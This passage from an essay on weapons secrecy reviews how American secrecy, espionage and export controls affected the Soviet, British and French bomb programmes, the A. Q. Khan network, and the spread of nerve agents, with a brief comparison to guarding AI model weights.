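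The lower figures fit better with what delayed the Soviet programme, which was the supply of uranium and plutonium. Its first experimental reactor started only on Christmas Day 1946, and its first reactor for producing plutonium in June 1948. The test came soon after the programme had enough plutonium for one bomb. Better bomb designs could not have sped up the supply of uranium. But spies also supplied information on reactors, and early reports from Britain had helped persuade the Soviet government to start a small programme during the war. A saving of one to two years seems a fair estimate, though nobody can know how long the programme would have taken without Fuchs.

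So even perfect security would probably have preserved the American monopoly only until 1950 or 1951, well short of Groves's estimate of twenty years.

### What secrecy delayed and what it could not

Secrecy could keep a particular design or measurement from a rival for a while, as the graphite paper suggests. But it could not stop a large country with good physicists from working out the rest, and it did not affect the supply of uranium. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that when countries have succeeded or failed in getting the bomb, the reason has usually been politics, cost, allies or enemies, and seldom access to written information. He doesn't think it is crazy to argue that any extra expense or delay caused by secrecy gives diplomats more time, but he says it is hard to find evidence for this.

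Lebovic and Mistry find it unsatisfying that Wellerstein, after nearly 500 pages on nuclear secrecy, admits to not knowing whether it works. They also argue that trying and failing to keep the bomb secret helped sour relations with the Soviet Union. Wellerstein acknowledges that the stakes were very high, but in their view he dismisses the main alternative, international control of atomic energy, too quickly. Rindzevičiūtė replies that Stalin was very unlikely to have accepted such controls in the 1940s. The timing supports her, since the Soviet Union was already racing to build a bomb while diplomats were discussing the American plan for control in 1946. Secrecy may have made the Cold War worse, but it probably wasn't what prevented a deal on international control.

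Aftergood complains that Wellerstein pays too little attention to reform. Between 1993 and 1997 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, and most of the secret research on laser fusion. Her successors were more cautious, but they could not take any of it back. Officials know that a release can't be undone, so they tend to keep too much secret. The harm from releasing one small fact might be enormous and permanent, while the benefit is usually modest, so waiting looks sensible every time, and a huge store of secrets has built up, many of which protect very little.

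Wellerstein makes an exception for technologies whose written information is itself the finished product, and gives computer virus code as an example. The weights of an AI model belong in the same class, so the case for guarding them is much stronger than it ever was for bomb designs.

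## The British and French bombs built despite American secrecy

Britain and France are better tests of American secrecy than the Soviet Union, because Soviet spying makes it hard to tell how much secrecy alone would have delayed the Soviet bomb. Both were American allies, and scientists from both countries worked on the wartime project. The United States then stopped sharing nuclear information with both countries, and each built a bomb without American help.

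### The wartime agreements

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. A committee of senior scientists, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and by September Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed to build one.

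President Roosevelt suggested a joint project in October 1941, but the British were not keen. They thought they were ahead in the science, and doubted that a country not yet at war could keep secrets. Within a year they had changed their minds, because wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By then General Groves was running the American project and telling the British very little. British officials considered building a bomb alone, but concluded that it would come too late to affect the war in Europe.

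Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, sets out its main terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent.
- The two countries would exchange information again, under a joint committee.
- The United States could limit any commercial benefit that Britain got from the project after the war.

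When the exchange resumed, the scale of the American effort staggered the British. The Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds in 1943.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. They promised that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses would continue after the defeat of Japan until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the promise, and after his death officials could not find the American copy. The British sent a photocopy, but Groves and others questioned whether it was genuine, according to the UK Defence Journal.

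Nineteen scientists from the British team worked at Los Alamos, and six headed joint groups. Most worked on the plutonium bomb, but none joined the groups that prepared the plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Groves later praised the British contribution but said the United States could have managed without it.

### The cut-off and the decision of January 1947

Congress did not know about the wartime agreements with Britain when it cut Britain off with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, because the administration had kept them quiet. Roger Makins, a British diplomat who negotiated with the Americans for years and later became ambassador in Washington, describes the shock in GBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, an interview for American public television. Makins doubted that knowing about the agreements would have changed many votes, because so many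 members believed the United States could keep atomic energy to itself.

On 8 January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a few other ministers secretly authorised work on a British bomb. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history blog, Britain was in desperate financial trouble, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, is remembered for insisting that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

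The ministers had several motives. Bevin said that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The Soviet Union looked threatening, and NATO, the alliance that would commit the United States to defending western Europe, was still two years away. In GBH's *Interview with Richard Powell, 1986*, Sir Richard Powell, later the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, attributed the decision to Britain's view of itself as a world power and its fear that the Americans would become isolationist again. Margaret Gowing concluded in *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history of the programme, that Britain had to make its own bomb to be sure of having a deterrent.

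Sharing information would not have met all these concerns. Britain could have had every American blueprint and still lacked a bomb it could use, or threaten to use, without American permission.

### What the British took home and what they had to work out again

William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air, learned in May 1947 that he would lead the design of Britain's bomb. No British scientist had seen the whole American project, so one of Penney's first steps was to combine the notes of everyone who had worked on it into one description of the plutonium bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017).

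The British and Soviet programmes both started with a good account of the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs was one of the main contributors to the British account and had given similar information to the Soviet Union.

The British knew much less about producing plutonium because the wartime exchange had largely left it out. They had to rely on their own research, much of it done at a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, to work out how to build large reactors, extract the plutonium and turn it into metal parts. Christopher Hinton, an engineer, was in charge of building the plants, John Cockcroft ran the research, and Penney was responsible for the weapon.

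A large research reactor started up in July 1948. The first production reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, followed in 1950 and was supplying usable plutonium by 1952. Canada supplied some more. On 3 October 1952 Penney's team exploded the bomb inside an old warship off north-west Australia, after the Americans refused to let Britain use their test site in Nevada.

Britain tested its bomb within months of getting the plutonium, so it had spent most of the time building reactors and chemical plants. The programme also had to compete for money and skilled people with post-war rebuilding and with armed forces that Britain could not really afford.

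Britain had enough uranium ore. Under a wartime arrangement it received half of what the Belgian Congo shipped, and by 1947 the Americans were badly short, which gave Britain something to bargain with. In January 1948 it agreed to let the United States have more of the ore and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it got some technical information, but the Americans became much less willing to share once they heard officially that Britain was building weapons.

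After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States considered a plan for British scientists to work there for a limited time. In early 1950, Fuchs confessed to spying. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

### The British hydrogen bomb and the 1958 agreement

The Americans exploded their first hydrogen bomb less than a month after the first British atomic test. In July 1954, Churchill's government decided to build one too. It feared a Soviet attack and worried that American recklessness would provoke one. Brown describes the British hydrogen bomb as an attempt to restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union.

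Britain held its first trials in the Pacific in May and June 1957, and newspapers reported them as hydrogen bomb tests. London Review of Books' *Britain’s Thermonuclear Bluff* points out that reporters must have written their stories about the second test before it happened, from an officer's briefing. The first real success came on 8 November 1957, with a 1.8-megaton explosion, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Lorna Arnold's history *Britain and the H-Bomb*, written with access to the official archives, covers four trials in 1957 and 1958.

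Britain took three years and four months to build a working hydrogen bomb after deciding to do so. The Americans had taken two years and nine months from President Truman's order in January 1950, with far more money and people. But the British had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible. They also continued to work with the Americans on detecting Soviet tests, and Makins remarked that people could hardly discuss how to monitor atomic weapons without learning quite a bit about the weapons.

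In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that their countries pool their efforts. The historian John Baylis notes that Eisenhower already thought the 1946 Act had been a mistake. In 1958 Congress changed the law, and Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defense Agreement that let them exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and equipment.

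The scientists could then compare their work. Fakley writes that the two countries' weapons technology had developed in "remarkably similar" ways. This may be generous, since Fakley worked for the British defence ministry and Penney edited the text. Makins said Britain had kept up in basic science, and in places had gone ahead, but was "lagging miles behind" in engineering. That fits Britain's resources, since a small group of good scientists could repeat the physics, but the country did not have the money to repeat years of American development and testing.

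After 1958 Britain based its weapons on American designs. It also acquired an American submarine reactor and later bought Polaris missiles. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, argues that the restored partnership ended Britain's attempt to have a truly independent deterrent.

### The French scientists in Canada

France was among the leaders in nuclear physics before the war. When it fell in June 1940, two members of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with nearly all the world's heavy water, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. They and a few other French scientists later joined the British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal.

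Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had been Marie Curie's assistant, reached the American project by a roundabout route. In 1941 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi wanted to hire him in New York, but the American authorities would not let them take on more foreigners. The Free French then offered him to the British, who sent him to the same project in July 1942 as their representative. In *Summer 1942 in Chicago*, Goldschmidt describes spending nearly four months in the laboratory of Glenn Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium.

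Goldschmidt then moved to Montreal, where his team developed its own method of extracting plutonium with very little American help. He told much of this story in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986).

On 11 July 1944 General de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, passed through Ottawa. Three of the French scientists got three minutes alone with him and told him about the bomb, although they had promised the British to keep the project secret. His government founded an atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), in October 1945. Goldschmidt thought the meeting was a small part of the reason it was founded so early.

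The French scientists went home with what they knew, but France got no official help. Joliot-Curie, who ran the science at the new commission, had become a communist, and Groves feared he would pass information to the Soviet Union. The British wanted to help, but the Quebec Agreement barred them from sharing information with third parties without American consent. Makins found this embarrassing, because Britain had also made promises to the French.

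### Uranium and plutonium in France

Uranium was a bigger problem, because the Americans and British were buying up all the ore they could. France could start only because of two pieces of luck. It had eight tons of uranium that a Belgian company had lent to Joliot-Curie's laboratory before the war, which the French had hidden in Morocco. The Norwegians also sold it five tons of heavy water. With these it started a small reactor at the end of 1948. Around then, prospectors found uranium in France itself. Goldschmidt said the country could not have had an independent programme without that discovery.

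Decades later, in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (Cohen, 1993), Goldschmidt estimated that a lack of Norwegian heavy water would have set France back three years. He thought this delay could have prevented France from building the bomb at all, because by then supporters of European integration might have been strong enough to block the programme. This is one participant's guess, but it shows how a technical delay can stop a programme if it lasts until the politics change.

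France did not aim for military quantities of plutonium until 1952, when a young minister, Félix Gaillard, obtained money for a five-year plan. The plan's reactors were supposed to produce about fifty kilograms a year. Makins thought that the French hardly needed foreign information on plutonium, because it was Goldschmidt's subject.

France had never signed the Quebec Agreement, so it was also free to publish what it knew. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the French revealed how they extracted plutonium, and Goldschmidt says this pushed the Americans and British into publishing their own methods. In 1956 France agreed to help Israel build a reactor at Dimona without international inspections. An ally inside the American system would probably have found both steps much harder.

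### How France decided to build a bomb

The French government took years to decide whether to build a bomb. In December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, gathered about forty people and heard half a dozen speak on each side. Goldschmidt, who was there, remembered Mendès France concluding that France was "nothing in international relations without the bomb". The prime minister told his finance minister to find money for a bomb and a nuclear submarine, but his government soon fell.

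His successor hesitated but paid for more plutonium. The next prime minister, Guy Mollet, came to office in 1956 promising to give up the bomb, but then changed his mind. That November, American pressure forced Britain and France to stop their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. After this humiliation, Goldschmidt said, Mollet was "fanatically in favor". The government secretly adopted a formal programme to build and test a weapon.

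West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons, and many French officials wanted a bomb partly because the Germans could not have one. Much of the French army opposed the bomb because the generals wanted the money for the war in Algeria.

Gaillard, by now prime minister, decided in early 1958 to hold the test in the first three months of 1960. De Gaulle returned to power a few months later and approved the plan. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. The governments before de Gaulle had taken most of the decisions, although people often think of it as his bomb.

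### The French hydrogen bomb and secret American help

France took another eight and a half years to test a hydrogen bomb, in August 1968. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), Pierre Billaud, who worked on the bomb, blames much of this delay on the French authorities, who did not support hydrogen bomb research until 1966. A tip from a foreign source then helped the scientists succeed within about two years. Billaud was defending his colleagues' record, but the dates support his account, since the project moved quickly once the government wanted it.

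American help came later. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in the magazine Foreign Policy that the United States had been secretly helping the French nuclear forces since 1973. His article, "The Covert French Connection", drew on interviews with more than 100 former officials. The White House confirmed that it had shared some information since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The French government admitted receiving technical help but insisted that its deterrent was independent.

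Documents released since then mostly support Ullman but date the start of American help earlier. France asked for help with its missiles in December 1969, and President Nixon decided to be "forthcoming" after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. At first the United States helped only with safety, computers and making existing missiles more reliable. The French said this help saved them time and money.

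Ullman's most striking claim was about "negative guidance". American law barred officials from giving France weapon designs, but the French could describe what they were doing and the Americans could tell them if it was wrong. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed this with the French defence minister in 1973. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes him as wanting to make the French "drool" for more, so that he could influence their policy in Europe. The documents do not show when, or how far, the Americans gave such guidance on warheads.

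This help came after the first French atomic and hydrogen bombs, so it cannot have sped up either one. It probably improved the missiles and later warheads.

### How much time secrecy cost them

The lags behind the United States look impressive at first sight.

| Country | First atomic test | Lag | First successful hydrogen bomb test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
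| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years | November 1957 | 5 years |
| France | February 1960 | 14½ years | August 1968 | nearly 16 years |

But most of this time had little to do with secrecy. Britain did not formally decide to build a bomb until seventeen months after Hiroshima, though it had begun planning for plutonium by September 1945. It then took five years and nine months to test one. Even with full American information on reactors and plutonium, it would have had to build the plants. The Manhattan Project took about three years with almost unlimited money, so a much poorer Britain would probably have needed at least four. A reasonable estimate is that the cut-off delayed the British bomb by one to two years.

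The Soviet programme provides a rough check on the estimate. It started with similar knowledge but took only four years from Hiroshima, because Stalin gave it priority over almost everything else. This suggests that money and priority explain much of the extra time Britain took. The estimate could still be wrong by a year either way, since nobody knows how many mistakes American advice would have prevented in the British plants.

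American secrecy probably delayed the British hydrogen bomb by less than a year. Britain's bomb came five years after the American one, but Britain spent twenty months of that time deciding whether to build it, and then took only seven months longer than the Americans had.

All these estimates are only about information. If the United States had given Britain plutonium or finished bombs, Britain could have become a nuclear power years earlier.

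The causes of the French delay are harder to separate. More than nine years passed between the founding of the CEA and Mendès France's meeting, and nearly two more before Mollet's government committed itself. France then needed only a little over three years to build a bomb, though it had been building reactors since the early 1950s. Secrecy about plutonium and weapon design might have added one or two years. The shortage of uranium could have added another two or three, but France was recovering from the war and might not have paid for a large programme anyway. These estimates are much less certain than the British one. For the hydrogen bomb, six of the eight and a half years passed before the government backed the work.

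These delays show the effect of withholding information from Britain and France while the United States kept improving its own weapons, but they do not show what the two countries would have done if the Americans had stopped. The pace in both countries depended heavily on what the government was willing to pay for, and an American halt might have made either government more or less willing.

### Did the cut-off make them more determined?

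Some of the people involved thought that American secrecy encouraged the programmes it was supposed to prevent. Holmes writes that the 1946 Act both crippled and encouraged the British effort. Goldschmidt said that he and his colleagues wanted to break the American monopoly partly because the Americans wanted to have one, and that the policy "obliged" France to go alone. He recalled that the scientists in Montreal became very anti-American when the exchange of information stopped in 1943. He suspected that this had encouraged one of them, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, to spy for the Soviet Union.

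The timing of Britain's decision counts against the strongest version of this claim. Britain had decided to make a bomb in 1941, when it was still ahead of the Americans. In November 1945, nine months before the Act, Churchill told Parliament that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. The cut-off probably made the decision easier to defend, and it made a separate British industry necessary, but Britain already wanted a bomb.

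Still, a generous American offer might have led to a smaller British programme. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was unsure whether Britain needed to produce its own bombs, and said it should have "the art rather than the article". His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, persuaded him that it needed the bombs themselves. Churchill went to Washington in January 1952 expecting to shame the Americans into sharing, but they refused.

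In France, resentment of the United States mattered, but most of it came from the Suez crisis. Goldschmidt doubted that more American help in the late 1950s would have changed French policy, because de Gaulle would never have accepted help that limited his freedom to use the bomb. De Gaulle later turned down a possible offer from President Kennedy for that reason.

Submarines provide the best evidence that refusing to help a follower can strengthen it. In December 1957 Eisenhower offered NATO allies the technology for nuclear submarine engines. A congressional committee blocked the agreement with France for fear that the information would reach the Soviet Union, and the United States sold France some enriched uranium but did not share the know-how. French engineers designed the reactor themselves and had a working engine by 1964. Goldschmidt called the refusal the greatest service the Americans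 could have done France, because French engineers learned to build the type of reactor that later supplied most of the country's electricity. Britain, which got the American design, had a nuclear submarine sooner but still relied on the United States for some of its nuclear materials in the 1980s.

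## Materials, export controls and the slow spread of nuclear and chemical weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. By that year only six had tested one, and Israel probably had untested weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

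A lack of know-how is a poor explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons, since so much of that know-how leaked decades ago. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, was badly wrong to think that anyone with a hundred million dollars could now become a nuclear power. Researchers have offered three other explanations: governments guard the fissile material, countries that want a bomb tend to manage their projects badly, and most countries do not want one.

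### Guarding the fissile material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting material from their power stations and laboratories.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members agree on lists of sensitive materials and equipment, but the group has no treaty or inspectors, and each government decides which exports to license.

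Fissile material suits this kind of control because the plants that make it are expensive and weapons-grade material has few civilian buyers. Advanced chips, the nearest equivalent for AI, have many civilian buyers. Muth argues that knowledge spreads every year while uranium gets no more plentiful and hardly any easier to enrich.

Iraq seems to support this explanation. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) reports that Iraq spent about a billion dollars over ten years and still had not made any weapons-grade uranium when the Gulf War began in 1991. But Iraq had problems besides getting material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that it had legally bought abroad, and that programme also stalled.

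The controls were also weak for much of the slowdown they are supposed to explain. The suppliers did not meet as a group between 1978 and 1991. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed most of Iraq's programme until the Gulf War exposed it. The suppliers then added equipment with both civilian and military uses to their lists, and inspectors began "acting less like tourists and more like detectives", as Hymans puts it. Nuclear projects had already been getting slower for twenty years before these changes.

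### Why later bomb projects took longer

Hymans compared all the countries whose leaders had clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. There were seventeen.

| Projects launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to a bomb, if successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India ran the early projects. Of the later ones, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, while Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Korea did not. Hymans did not classify Iran as a success or a failure. Iran still had no known bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, roughly forty years after its project began.

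If technical difficulty decided the outcome, later projects should have been faster, because they had more published knowledge to draw on and better equipment to buy. Wealth does not explain the difference either. China was very poor when it built its bomb, and the countries that failed to build one were on average richer per person than those that succeeded.

Hymans blames poor management for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers who cooperate and make technical decisions on technical grounds. Rulers who govern through fear and personal loyalty tend to destroy these working habits, and they interfere more when they want the bomb more.

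In 1987 Mahdi Obeidi led Iraq's team working on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked him how long it would take to get the first one working. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run.

China, by contrast, tested a bomb nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from Mao's politics. If Nie had kept to the schedule, the Cultural Revolution would have started before the test, and many of the scientists might have ended up working on pig farms.

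In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), three reviewers praise Hymans's book on the subject, but two of them doubt that management explains as much as he claims. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union should have failed by Hymans's account, yet it had the second most efficient project. The United States had the most efficient one, but it scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa or Israel on Hymans's measure of government quality. Gaurav Kampani objects that Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani also blames Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled people, and asks why the same regime managed to build chemical weapons and ballistic missiles.

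All of Iraq's weapons programmes ran under the same dictator and the same bureaucracy, so bad management alone cannot explain why the nuclear one failed. Bad management probably does the most harm when the task is very hard, and making fissile material was the hardest task Iraq attempted.

The comparison also involves few countries. The seventeen-year average is based on three successes, one of which, South Africa's, was fairly quick. Some of the failures had outside causes. South Korea gave up in the 1970s under American pressure, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Even so, decades of leaks did not make bomb projects faster on average, which is hard to explain if lack of knowledge was the main obstacle.

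### Countries that never tried

Most countries that could build a nuclear weapon have not tried. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to advise the State Department, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that many seem satisfied with being able to build one if they ever need to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but stopped there. Kemp thinks most such countries value their economic and security ties with the United States and its friends more than a weapon they don't urgently need.

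Hymans adds that nuclear weapons are useless for nearly all military purposes. Experts predicted a rush of new nuclear powers after India's 1974 test, and again after later tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, but the rush never happened.

Alliances also reduce demand for nuclear weapons. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, notes that the countries most likely to build them quickly include American allies such as Japan and South Korea. These countries have modern industries and competent governments, and they rely on an American promise to protect them with nuclear weapons. If they stopped believing that promise, export controls would probably not hold them back for long.

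The NPT makes such decisions harder to reverse, because a member that wants a bomb has to cheat or leave. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, is impressed by how few have cheated. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and says that all except Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. But this leaves out North Korea, which joined in 1985, broke the rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The members also find it hard to agree on anything new. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and that those of 2015 and 2022 failed over other regional disputes.

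Lack of demand is probably the main reason there are nine nuclear powers rather than thirty. It doesn't explain why Iraq and Libya, which wanted a bomb, failed to get one. Demand also depends partly on the other barriers, since a government might want a bomb more if it could get one cheaply within a year than if it faced two decades of expense and sanctions.

### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

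Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that export controls no longer prevent countries from building nuclear weapons. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly any country could now build it without foreign help or goods that export controls could block. Secret studies by the American and British governments support this view. A hidden centrifuge plant would also be very hard to detect.

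Kemp examined about twenty national centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, drawing on the same research, gives a slightly different figure and says that thirteen of the twenty countries that built enrichment plants had no outside help. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a serious barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

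Secrecy did little to stop the centrifuge from spreading. The United States began trying to classify the technology again in 1960, and reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to protect it, according to the National Security Archive. But Wellerstein, in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), points out that foreigners working outside the United States had made all the key advances, so the American rules mainly restricted Americans. One of them was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and went home in 1956 with what he could remember.

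Kemp and Muth disagree about whether uranium has become easier to enrich. If Kemp is right, the scarcity of material protects the world much less than Muth believes, and governments have to address the reasons countries want nuclear weapons.

The evidence shows that many countries can build centrifuges, but it supports the rest of Kemp's argument less well. Some of those countries, such as Sweden and Italy, were advanced industrial countries, so their success is weak evidence of what a poor country could do. A weapons programme also has to run many machines reliably for a long time, and Iraq never reached that stage. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

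Kemp would still keep export controls because they help to stop the best centrifuges from spreading and hinder badly run programmes. They also force countries to develop centrifuges and solve problems on their own, which takes time.

### The A. Q. Khan network

Several of the countries that most wanted centrifuges bought them from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had learned about the technology in the Netherlands.

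In May 1972 Khan took a job at a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week he had visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without the necessary clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year he spent sixteen days translating documents on advanced German centrifuges, unsupervised. When he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly a hundred suppliers.

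Khan may not have planned this from the start. *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, says his employers gave him the secret documents because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. They also let him take papers home to translate with his wife's help. The file contains no sign that he had come to the Netherlands to steal. Officials had assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information that might help another country get a bomb, although the vetting was not designed to check for that. Twice in the following years, American intelligence officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him.

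Khan got his own laboratory in July 1976, and Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after his return to Pakistan. By the mid-1980s, the country had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Weak export controls helped by letting Khan buy parts from companies he knew from his old job.

From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology as well as buying it. Iran was the first known customer, Libya followed, and North Korea probably did too. In 1990 Khan apparently offered Iraq a bomb design, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. Libya paid more than $100 million and received a weapon design along with the equipment. In October 2003 a ship bound for Libya turned out to be carrying parts for a thousand centrifuges, and two months later Libya gave up its programme and told inspectors who had supplied it. Khan confessed on television in February 2004,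 and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

Squassoni argues in *Closing Pandora's Box* that export controls are supposed to buy time to persuade countries not to build a bomb, and that the controls fail when one supplier can provide everything. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid it to share its nuclear know-how.

Yet Libya got almost nothing out of its purchases. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing crates, according to Hymans. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* explains that dictators like these weaken state institutions to stay in power, and then lack the means to run a complex technical project.

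Khan arrived in Pakistan with drawings and a list of suppliers. Pakistan could use them because it had capable engineers, a government that gave Khan a free hand, and Khan himself, who had seen a working plant. His change of employer probably saved Pakistan years. Libya later bought whole machines and a bomb design, but it was less able to use them and did not get the same result.

### The nerve agents that Germany kept secret

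Chemical weapons require no ingredient as scarce as fissile material, so any barrier to making them must come mostly from secrecy, the skill involved or a decision not to make them.

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Sarin followed in 1938. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War, and the Allies had nothing comparable. A captured German chemist told British interrogators about a new gas in 1943, but the British did not take the report seriously enough. They did not learn what Germany had until spring 1945, when they captured some German shells and analysed the contents.

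Germany kept its nerve agents secret for more than eight years, twice as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted. The Allies were not looking for nerve agents, because no attack like the one on Hiroshima had shown them that such weapons were possible.

The Germans did not realise how well they had kept their nerve agents secret. In 1943 Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist, told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, partly because some of the chemistry had appeared in published papers and patents. Fear of retaliation may have been one reason Hitler never used nerve agents.

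After the Second World War, the Allies had samples of German nerve agents, documents about them, and German chemists to question. The Soviet Union also took equipment from the main tabun plant. The United States was mass-producing sarin by the mid-1950s. Secrecy had delayed the Allies for years, but it could not slow them much once they had the samples and access to the chemists.

### Iraq and the Australia Group

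Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had caused casualties. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies, often legally. Several governments tightened their export rules, but the rules differed, so a buyer turned away by one country could try another.

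In June 1985 fifteen countries met in Brussels, at Australia's suggestion, to align their export controls. The group they formed, the Australia Group, now has more than forty members. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is informal. Members agree on lists of chemicals and production equipment, and later added biological materials, but each country issues its own licences. Most of the listed goods have peaceful uses, such as making pesticides or plastics, so members license the trade rather than ban it.

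The Australia Group's export controls came too late to stop Iraq's chemical weapons programme, which already had factories and stocks of ingredients. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people. Export controls cannot make common chemicals scarce, but they can make a programme slower and more expensive, and suspicious orders can alert other governments to it.

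### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with thousands of followers, university-trained chemists and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought chemicals and equipment through front companies. In the early 1990s it built a factory near Mount Fuji to produce tens of tonnes of sarin, but the plant leaked, broke down and never worked as planned.

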